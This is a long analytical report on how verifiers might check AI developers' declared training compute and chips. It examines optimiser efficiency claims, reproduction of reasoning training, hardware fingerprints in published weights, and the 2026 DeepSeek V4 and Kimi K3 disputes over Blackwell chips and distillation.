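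Results from two more papers differ just as widely. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of less than 1.2x. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, in line with Moonshot's result, and that the gain grows slightly with model size.

The largest of these tests contradicts the prediction that Muon would lose its advantage at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models on one to three trillion tokens, including an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion, of which 8 billion are active. Muon consistently beat AdamW. Unlike Muon, AdamW got worse with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens. Large batches make it easier to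 spread training over many chips, so tests with small batches may understate Muon's value to large developers. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, only about a seventieth of the compute used to pre-train V3.

Training on fewer tokens doesn't always take less time. In tests on small language models in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon did better than AdamW whenever both were given the same amount of text, but AdamW did better when they were compared by training time, because the extra matrix calculations took up over half of Muon's training time. That share is much smaller on large models. When NVIDIA measured Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, on 256 of its chips, Muon accounted for 51 of the 1,080 trillion operations that each chip did per second. The parameter-based estimate of training compute leaves out this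 extra 5%.

A verifier that relies on the developer's figure for Muon can get a very different remainder from one that relies on independent tests. In the example of a 10x apparent gain, the remainder is 1.9x if Muon is worth 2x, as Moonshot claimed, and 3.5x if it is worth 1.1x. The verifier also has to avoid counting the same gain twice. Muon includes a form of momentum (a running average of past adjustments) that also improves AdamW when added on its own. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW with that addition did about as well as Muon. Multiplying Muon's gain by the gain from this momentum would therefore overstate what the recipe explains.

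### Reproducing R1's reasoning training

Outsiders could repeat R1's reinforcement learning much more cheaply than V3's pre-training, because DeepSeek published V3's weights and they can start from those. DeepSeek's declared 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero would cost about $200,000 at $2 an hour. The method is also fairly simple. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format. Each answer then gets an advantage over the group of answers to the same question:

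Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

The formula also explains why a small-scale reproduction can fail even when the method works. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, no answer scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. With groups of 16 answers, and ignoring the reward for format, a model that solves a question one time in ten will produce at least one correct answer in 81% of groups, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand will do so in only 1.6%. Epoch AI likewise says that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model because rewards are less rare at the start. An outsider who tries R1's method on a weak model with few chips might therefore see no improvement and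 wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had exaggerated.

Missing details are another obstacle. A team working from DeepSeek's first paper on R1 would have had to guess the batch size, as Epoch AI did, so it could have followed the published method and still used far more or far less compute than DeepSeek. It would also have needed a large set of questions whose answers a program can check.

After OpenAI's o1, other developers built their own reasoning models, which showed that the general approach works for more than one team. This is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's compute, because those developers used their own base models and data, and because a model can also learn to reason from another model's answers. Learning this way takes little text. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them reasoning samples from an earlier version of R1. Epoch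 AI estimates the total at 6.4 billion tokens, a negligible amount of training. Qwen2.5, a model from another Chinese developer, scored 94.3% on MATH at 32 billion parameters after distillation from R1, against 97.3% for R1. An outsider who matches R1 through distillation has copied its abilities without testing whether the original training could have produced them at the declared compute.

This contamination is hard to rule out because R1's answers have been on the internet since January 2025, and recent web text probably contains many of them. A verifier that wants a clean reproduction should use text collected before the model's release and a base model whose training data it can inspect.

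### Open training projects

Fully open projects come closest to meeting that condition, because they publish their data and code as well as their weights. The 2025 tests by Wen and colleagues were part of one such project, Marin, whose code and training records are public. The tests used a mixture of public text modelled on that of OLMo 2, an open model from the institute Ai2. The mixture's three collections total about 4.1 trillion tokens, less than a third of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported for V3. Marin later tested the modified Muon on an 8-billion-parameter model with 159 billion tokens. The final loss was 0.04 lower than with AdamW, but researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

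Marin's tests are useful to a verifier because their compute and data are both known. They aren't an attempt to reproduce a leading model, and the largest of them is tiny compared with V3's training run.

Epoch AI cites a larger efficiency gain from Olmo 3, a later model in the Ai2 series, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many tokens. If the comparison is fair, a team that publishes its method can make a gain about that large without undisclosed chips. But Ai2 used distillation in training, so some of the capability came from another model, and Epoch AI treats 6x as an upper bound.

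Open data matters because data may explain more of a gain than any technique a developer describes in detail. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better text produced about three times the gain of better model recipes. Developers publish their architectures far more readily than their training text. A verifier that faithfully reproduces the architecture and optimiser but trains on ordinary public text should therefore expect to fall short of an honest developer's result, perhaps by a wide margin. It could narrow the gap by training on a sample of the developer's data under supervision, which would show how much the data contributes without making the developer publish it.

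### What success and failure are worth

At the rate V3's chips achieved, about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU hour, a full-scale reproduction of a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 8 million GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $17 million, assuming the first attempt worked. A treaty body could afford that occasionally, but it would have to train a model of the size that the agreement restricts.

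Smaller runs take much less compute, but the Muon tests show that their results can carry over poorly to larger models. The researchers disagreed about whether the gain shrinks between 0.1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and a prediction for 7 billion looked wrong once NVIDIA tested 8 billion. A verifier limited to small runs should train several sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size. It should also tune the older method as carefully as the new one, because an undertuned baseline can produce an apparent 2x gain where none exists.

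If outsiders reproduce the gain, they have shown that the method can deliver the result at the declared compute. But a dishonest developer could have published a working method and still trained its own model for five times as long, perhaps because it hadn't perfected the method when training began, or because it wanted a better model than the method alone would give.

A failed reproduction is ambiguous too, because the developer may have left out a trick, or the outsiders may lack its experience or equipment. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon at large scale partly to circumstances that other teams may not share. Moonshot's training software happened to store the model's weights in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions no longer do. Most of the matrices in Moonshot's model were also small, which limited the extra computation Muon required. A competent team with newer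 software and a different model design could find Muon too slow to be worthwhile, even though Moonshot had reported its results honestly.

Suppose that after testing the model, the verifier puts the probability of hidden compute at 10%. Suppose also that outsiders would reproduce an honest gain 60% of the time, and would match a gain that came partly from hidden compute 30% of the time, because they might find improvements of their own or benefit from distillation. A successful reproduction then lowers the probability of hidden compute to about 5%, and a failed one raises it to about 16%. To learn more from reproduction attempts, the verifier would have to make honest gains easier to reproduce, for example by requiring the developer to hand over its settings, code and data.

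### How quickly others catch up

A verifier that runs no experiments can still watch how long other developers take to reach the same efficiency. Their results are informative because a developer that uses a rival's method in a large training run could lose the cost of the run if the method doesn't work.

Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Developers of language models can be as quick once they know something is possible, but they still have to work out the details and then spend perhaps three months on a training run.

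Muon spread more slowly. The first prominent model trained with a version of Muon after Moonshot's February 2025 paper was Moonshot's own Kimi K2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that have since used it. This adoption is good evidence that Muon helps in large runs, where independent tests are scarce. It doesn't show that the gain is 2x, since even a 10% saving would be worthwhile on a large run.

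The verifier has to allow for the progress that other developers would have made without the published method. Suppose a model needs a tenth of the compute of comparable models released at the same time. If catch-up progress is 16x a year, others will reach that efficiency in about ten months anyway. Matching it after three months is therefore good evidence that the method works, but matching it after a year is hardly evidence at all. If catch-up progress is 3x a year, others would need a little over two years, so a match after one year would still be some evidence.

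The longer a result goes unmatched, the more suspicious it becomes. If the method is public and rivals have reason to use it, but nobody comes close to the declared efficiency after two years, then the developer either left something important out of the published method or understated its compute. Before treating this as evidence of hidden compute, the verifier should check whether rivals tried the method, because developers with plenty of chips may have found it easier to train a larger model.

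## What do a model's weights reveal about how it was trained?

Even a successful reproduction doesn't show which chips the developer used. For that, a verifier needs evidence that the developer didn't choose, and published weights can contain some. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese developers. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and exporting the chips to China requires a US licence. The group's report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, looks for a hardware fingerprint, a numerical pattern in a model's weights that indicates the type of chip that created them. The fingerprint is good evidence of the type of chip, but it provides almost no information about how much training the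 chips did.

### Why starting values depend on the chip

Before training begins, developers set each weight to a number from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one starting number, called the seed. Anyone who runs the same software with the same seed and settings gets the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A chip quickly fills billions of weights with random numbers by dividing the work among parallel workers called threads. The number of threads determines where each random number goes. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats DePue's simplified example. With 48 threads, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Only the first 40 positions get the same number in both cases.

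The number of threads depends in turn on how many processor cores the chip has. (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors.) According to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, PyTorch, the software that DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads per core for a large enough job, so

threads = 2,048 × cores

An H100, H200 or H800 has 132 cores and therefore 270,336 threads. A B200 or B300 has 148 cores and 303,104 threads, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152 cores and 311,296 threads. Given the same seed, the three groups generate the same numbers but put them in different positions.

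Other researchers had already noticed parts of this. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) described how random number generators differ between software frameworks and hardware, and treated the differences as a security risk. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) found that PyTorch's generator, Philox, is open to practical attacks that need little computation.

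### Finding the seed and the layout

Training changes almost all of a language model's weights, and most keep only a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. But the model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and some tokens never appear in the training text, for example because the developer reserved them for later use. The rows for those tokens can keep their starting values exactly.

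DePue searched for the combination of seed and thread layout that best reproduced these remains. He then tested the best match, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search. This test matters because the search covered roughly 6 trillion combinations, so some would match fairly well by luck.

He measured the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what unrelated numbers would typically produce. In a simple test of this kind, the correlation between two unrelated sets of n numbers scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so

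sigma = correlation × √n

A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to see on a graph, but over 25 million weights its significance is 0.01 × 5,000 (the square root of 25 million), or 50 sigma. A method can therefore identify a chip with great confidence from weights that training has almost completely rewritten.

Unemployment Labs estimated that the strongest match produced by chance in 6 trillion attempts would be about 8 sigma. That looks slightly cautious, because under a normal distribution one random combination in 6 trillion would exceed about 7.3 sigma, and the chance that any of them would exceed 8 is less than 1%. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test DePue reported was 20 sigma.

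| Developer | Hopper pattern | Blackwell pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, B200 or B300), V4-Pro (April 2026, GB200 or GB300) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026) | K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026), both GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, B200 or B300) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, GB200 or GB300) |

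The six Blackwell models probably came from five training runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training. The newest models DePue could analyse from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. He found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on another kind of AI chip.

### How good is the evidence?

DePue's other tests matter more than the size of the sigma, because a high sigma rules out luck but not a mistake in the method or other hardware that leaves the same pattern.

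He had recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, which made the comparison unusually clean. He ran ordinary PyTorch with that seed on two real chips, an H100 and a B300. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news article, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving starting values. V3 has 671 billion weights, so about one in 12 million survived exactly. The B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 rows chosen from V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining 8. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's surviving rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the matches.

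The physical test for Kimi K3 was smaller. DePue rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 rows he tested. For the other models, the Blackwell finding rests on the search and the statistics.

DePue also checked 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and the fingerprint matched the disclosure every time. With so few cases, the method's true error rate could still be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level. More test cases would be hard to find because few developers name their training chips, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform as of May 2026.

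DePue's method identifies the chips that created a model's starting values, but a developer can move the model to other chips before training it. Developers who disclose hardware normally name the chips they trained on. Since the disclosed chips matched the fingerprint in all 24 cases, developers probably tend to initialise and train on the same type of chip. The six models were therefore likely trained on Blackwell chips too, though developers who disclose their hardware may not be typical. DePue claims only that the fingerprint supports this inference "without proving" it.

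Different parts of one model's weights can match different chips. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on older weights that match Hopper, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300.

The only alternative that DePue identified is AMD's MI300X chip, which the US also restricts from export to China. When he activated only 148 or 152 of an MI300X's usual 304 processing units, it produced the same layouts as Blackwell. He told Nvidia and AMD chips apart by a small difference in how they do one calculation. V4-Flash has 377 surviving values for which the two would give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

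The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up the whole initialising cluster in the same odd way. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on what engineers usually do rather than on evidence in the weights. The distinction hardly matters for export controls, since both chips need a licence.

### Who has checked it?

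Independent confirmation was still limited in the days after publication. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked his results, but he didn't name them. Both companies compete with the four Chinese developers. The same article cites a 14 November analysis in which New Runtime found that the public code repository covered five sets of weights, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

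Kasanmascheff instead wrote that DePue was offering reviewers the scripts and test outputs on request. Perhaps only some of the material was public. None of the sources reviewed for The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* included comment from the named companies.

A verifier can run this test independently by downloading the weights and renting one chip of each type. Once it has the seed, it doesn't need to repeat the search. It only has to generate the starting values and compare them with a few hundred rows, which takes little computation. Very little other evidence about a developer's hardware is this easy for a suspicious party to check. An accused developer could also run the test to defend itself.

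### How large were the clusters?

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwell chips each of the five runs needed.

| Model | Lowest estimate of chips | Best estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
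| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

To get these numbers, DePue calculated each run's training compute with the usual parameter-based formula, then worked out how many Blackwell chips could have done that much computation. He assumed 35% utilisation, a run of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash) and training on the same type of chip that initialised the model. The fingerprint doesn't show how many chips the developer had, because the thread count is a property of a single chip.

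The first two assumptions, utilisation and training time, account for much of the width of the ranges. The figure of 2,500 chips for Kimi K3 assumes 35% utilisation for two and a half months. At 20% utilisation for two months, K3 would have needed about 5,500 chips, and at 60% for three months, about 1,200. The published range is wider still, presumably because the amount of training text is also uncertain.

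As a check, DePue applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The agreement depends on which peak speed he used. V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 55 days comes to about 2,000 chips at 35% of 10^15 FLOP per second, the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. But V3 mostly used 8-bit numbers, and 35% of the 8-bit speed would give about 1,000 chips. So DePue's 35% seems to be a percentage of the 16-bit speed. A developer that got 35% of the 8-bit speed from its Blackwell chips would have needed only half as many as he estimates.

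Published figures for the same runs also disagree. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro. In the Indian Express, Barik reports about 12,000 chips in total for the five runs (range 7,000 to 22,000), but the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. The larger figures probably come from a different version of the report. DePue wrote that he isn't confident in the chip estimates, and the gap between versions suggests his doubt is justified.

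For a verifier looking for hidden compute, a bigger problem than imprecision is that the estimates depend on the number of training tokens, and outsiders generally have only the developer's word for it. The invented developer from earlier trained on 59.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 H800s and declared a quarter of each. DePue's arithmetic, applied to the declared tokens, gives about 2,000 chips, which agrees with the false declaration. The fingerprint check wouldn't catch the developer either, because the fingerprint would match Hopper, as declared.

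A fingerprint can reveal that a developer declared the wrong type of chip. Suppose a developer says it trained on 2,048 H800s for 54 days, but its weights match Blackwell. Either it only initialised the model on chips it didn't mention, or it trained on them too. If it trained on them, the same number of chip-hours could have produced more than twice the declared FLOP, because a Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H800 in the same number format. The verifier could ask the developer about the false or incomplete statement, and would have a reason to recalculate the maximum size of the run.

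### Place, ownership and law

A model's weights don't show where the training chips were. A Chinese developer could have used Blackwell chips in a data centre in Malaysia, rented them over the internet from a foreign company, or bought smuggled ones. Fernholz opens *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* by describing the models as trained on restricted chips, but then explains that the developers may not have broken export law, because the chips could have been offshore.

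Bruno Ferreira writes in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* that renting chips abroad is legal, as far as he could tell. Owning them may be different, because Kasanmascheff notes that US licensing rules can also cover advanced chips exported to a company outside China if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

A Hopper reading is even less useful for judging whether a developer obtained its chips legally. The H100, H200 and H800 have the same number of cores, so they leave the same pattern. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with export rules, and the US now allows exports of the H200 to China under certain conditions. A fingerprint can't show which of the three chips a developer used, or when it got them. The H800 labels for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 in DePue's table of results come from the developers.

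The method also needs published weights that still contain a recognisable pattern. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Ordinary differences in software or training might remove the pattern, so its absence doesn't show that a developer has something to hide. A developer that knew about the method could also avoid leaving the pattern. DePue's results are probably this clear because none of these developers expected anyone to look, and a verifier shouldn't count on that once an agreement is in force.

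### Can weights show how much training a model had?

A verifier can count a model's active parameters exactly from its published weights. There are also a few ways it might try to infer the number of training tokens from them.

The most obvious way to estimate training compute from a model's weights is to work backwards from its loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a loss 5% lower than expected would imply 2.8 times as much compute, and one 10% lower would imply 8.2 times as much. Better data and methods also lower the loss, so this method can't separate efficiency from hidden compute any better than benchmark scores can.

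The faded starting values are a more interesting possibility. Many developers use weight decay, so the starting values fade as training goes on. If nothing else affected them, the share that remained would be

remaining share = exp(−decay × average learning rate × steps)

where the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. With a decay of 0.1, an average learning rate of 0.0001 and 200,000 steps, the exponent is −2 and about 14% of the original signal remains. After 400,000 steps, under 2% does. Once a verifier has recovered the seed, it can regenerate the original values and measure how much of them is left, which would work as a rough clock.

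This clock doesn't measure the number of training tokens, though. Doubling the learning rate and halving the steps fades the starting values by the same amount. More importantly, the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step, and the formula doesn't include tokens per step. A run of 200,000 steps uses 10 trillion tokens at 50 million per step and 40 trillion at 200 million per step, but the starting values fade equally in both cases. A fourfold understatement of tokens could therefore go unnoticed.

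The fading of the starting values might still be useful as one more concordance check. If a developer declares its decay, learning rate and number of steps, the verifier can calculate how much of the starting values should remain and compare that with the weights. The formula comes only from how the training algorithm works, and learning overwrites the starting values in ways it ignores. A verifier would have to calibrate it on open models with public training records, and the result might be too noisy to use. Rows that survive bit for bit, such as those for reserved tokens that never appear in the text, are no help because they are the same after a week of training as after a year.

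Closed models, which the developer offers only as a service, are harder still. Teaching slides from the USC INK Lab on language-model forensics describe such a model as one that takes in text and returns text, perhaps with the probabilities of the words it chose. Even this access can reveal something about the model's size. A typical language model ends by multiplying a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only d independent ways, and somebody who collected enough complete lists could calculate d exactly. But the width doesn't show how many layers the model has or how many experts each token uses, so two models of the same width could differ several-fold in active parameters. Neither the width nor the number of active parameters depends on how long the developer trained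 the model.

Outputs can also carry traces of the hardware. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* reports tests of models in dozens of combinations of hardware and software. In nearly all cases, repeated runs with the same settings gave results identical to the last bit, and changes in the set-up altered them in consistent ways. An inspector with access to a model and its recorded outputs might use this to check which chips produced those outputs.

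A developer may have generated synthetic training data on machines it didn't declare. To help check this, an inspector could rerun the model that wrote the data on a sample of the text and see whether the declared set-up gives the same numbers. The amount of compute would remain uncertain, because it depends on how many answers the developer generated and threw away, and the answers it kept contain no record of the discarded ones.

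## What happened when DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 raised the question in 2026?

US officials accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using restricted Blackwell chips months before anyone reported Blackwell traces in their models' weights. The officials published no evidence, and neither company disclosed which chips it had used.

### An accusation before the model

In December 2025 the technology news outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information's unnamed sources said the chips first went to data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, and that people dismantled the equipment after it passed inspection and shipped it to China.

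On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official expected DeepSeek to remove traces of the chips before releasing the model, and thought the company had probably distilled American models. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to US export controls but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

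An anonymous statement with no evidence is worth little by itself, but this one was specific enough for outsiders to check parts of it later.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April in two sizes. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and 33 trillion training tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The parameter-based formula gives

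V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3 and falls just short of the EU's 10^25 threshold. But the formula leaves out the extra calculations required by the Muon optimiser, which DeepSeek used. If they added 5%, as in NVIDIA's measurement of Kimi K2, the total would be about 1.02 × 10^25. That total excludes post-training, in which DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and used the specialists to teach the final model.

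DeepSeek did not say what hardware it had trained V4 on, as Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* pointed out, and the press gave opposite answers. Huawei had announced that its Ascend chips could run V4, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had also trained the model on them. The newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* argued that DeepSeek had almost certainly used Nvidia chips, because no other maker's software was mature enough for a training run of that size.

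DeepSeek stated in its model card that it pre-trains mainly on public internet data and licensed data, all collected legally. This doesn't rule out distillation, because public web pages can contain other models' answers.

V4-Pro was not obviously too good for its declared compute. DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported by NDTV, put leading Chinese open models, including V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. If catch-up progress is 16x a year, a developer four to seven months behind should need 2.5 to 5 times less compute than the model it matches. At 3x a year, it should need 1.4 to 1.9 times less. At the faster rate, the declared figure would be unremarkable if the closed models had taken up to about 2.4 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The closed models' developers don't publish their training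 compute, so a verifier couldn't take the comparison any further.

V4-Flash looks more surprising. DeepSeek reports that it matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning, although its pre-training took about a quarter less arithmetic than V3's. To do that, though, V4-Flash needs a larger budget of tokens when it answers, and it does worse than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge. Both are typical of a small model that makes up for its size with computation at answer time. (DeepSeek's best-known efficiency figure for V4-Pro, 27% of the arithmetic per token of its predecessor V3.2, is for running the model on million-token texts and says nothing about training.)

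### Kimi K3 and the 2.5x claim

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights and a technical report by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active. In its launch post, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that it beat every other model in the company's own tests. K3 also entered Arena's coding leaderboard in first place, the first Chinese model to do so.

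Moonshot claimed an "approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency" for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* paraphrased this as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. If the claim is right, K2's methods would have needed about 2.5 times as much compute to produce an equally capable model. Moonshot attributed the gain to three design changes and better training and data recipes.

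Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) reduces the computation needed for long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. With KDA, the model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. For each new token, it lets parts of the summary fade at different rates, looks up what the summary already holds for that token, and writes in only the difference. Because the summary can't preserve every detail, K3 still uses ordinary attention, in the compressed form DeepSeek invented, in 24 of its 93 layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed this layout from the configuration file Moonshot published.

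Attention Residuals let a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. Normally each layer receives only a running total of earlier outputs, which dilutes the early results. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot grouped the layers into blocks because giving each of the 93 layers separate access to every earlier layer's output would take too many computing resources.

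The change to expert routing, called Stable LatentMoE, limits traffic between chips. K2 sent each token to 8 of its 384 experts, and K3 sends it to 16 of 896. To make up for this, K3 halves the width of the data it sends to each expert, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584:

K2: 8 × 7,168 = 57,344

K3: 16 × 3,584 = 57,344

The traffic per layer stays the same, although K3 has about 50% more layers. To balance the load between experts, Moonshot now calculates each expert's correction directly from the distribution of routing scores, whereas DeepSeek-V3 adjusted it in small fixed steps.

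These changes improve efficiency in different ways. KDA reduces arithmetic, mostly on long texts. Attention Residuals might help the model learn more from the same arithmetic. Halving the data width mainly saves communication time, which lowers chip-hours but not FLOPs. A verifier would therefore need to know whether Moonshot's 2.5x is per FLOP or per chip-hour.

The size of the claimed gain gives little reason for suspicion. K3 came out a year after K2, so the gain is 2.5x a year, slightly below the usual 3x estimate for pre-training. Moonshot had also been describing the methods for some time. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traced them to a March talk by Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, at an Nvidia conference. The better reason for doubt is that both sides of the comparison come from Moonshot. Several independent tests of its earlier claim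 about Muon found smaller gains than it reported, and the 2.5x also includes data that outsiders can't inspect.

### What Moonshot left out

The K3 technical report runs to 47 pages but omits most of what a concordance check needs. Tencent's technology desk noted in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, that Moonshot had not disclosed the number or type of chips used for the main pre-training run, the GPU hours or the total number of training tokens. Moonshot did publish the token count for K2, in *Kimi K2* (2025).

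| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip type | Pre-training compute by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | H800 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | H800 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Not disclosed | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 104 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

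Outsiders could make one of the two estimates for V4-Pro and neither for K3. Training K3 would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it used as many tokens as K2, and 2.1 × 10^25 if it used as many as V4-Pro. K3 would pass the EU threshold at 16 trillion tokens, only 3% more than K2 used. Unemployment Labs' chip estimate for K3 can't serve as an independent estimate because it is based on an assumed token count.

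Developers often don't say which chips they trained a model on. Hugging Face found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 models it analysed. More unusually, both developers here named their chips when they were using export-compliant H800s, and had stopped by the time their weights matched Blackwell. Legal caution would explain the change, but so would a wish to keep costs and methods from competitors.

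Strictly speaking, K3 is a case of missing information, because Moonshot gave no total for the model's training compute. It therefore made no claim about the total that could turn out to be false, and the ratio of true to declared compute can't be calculated.

### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

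The main objection was that Fable had been open to the public only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that Moonshot had made no public response by 23 July. But one of its employees, Randy Xian, joked publicly that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Hamit adds that the Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before, crediting the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

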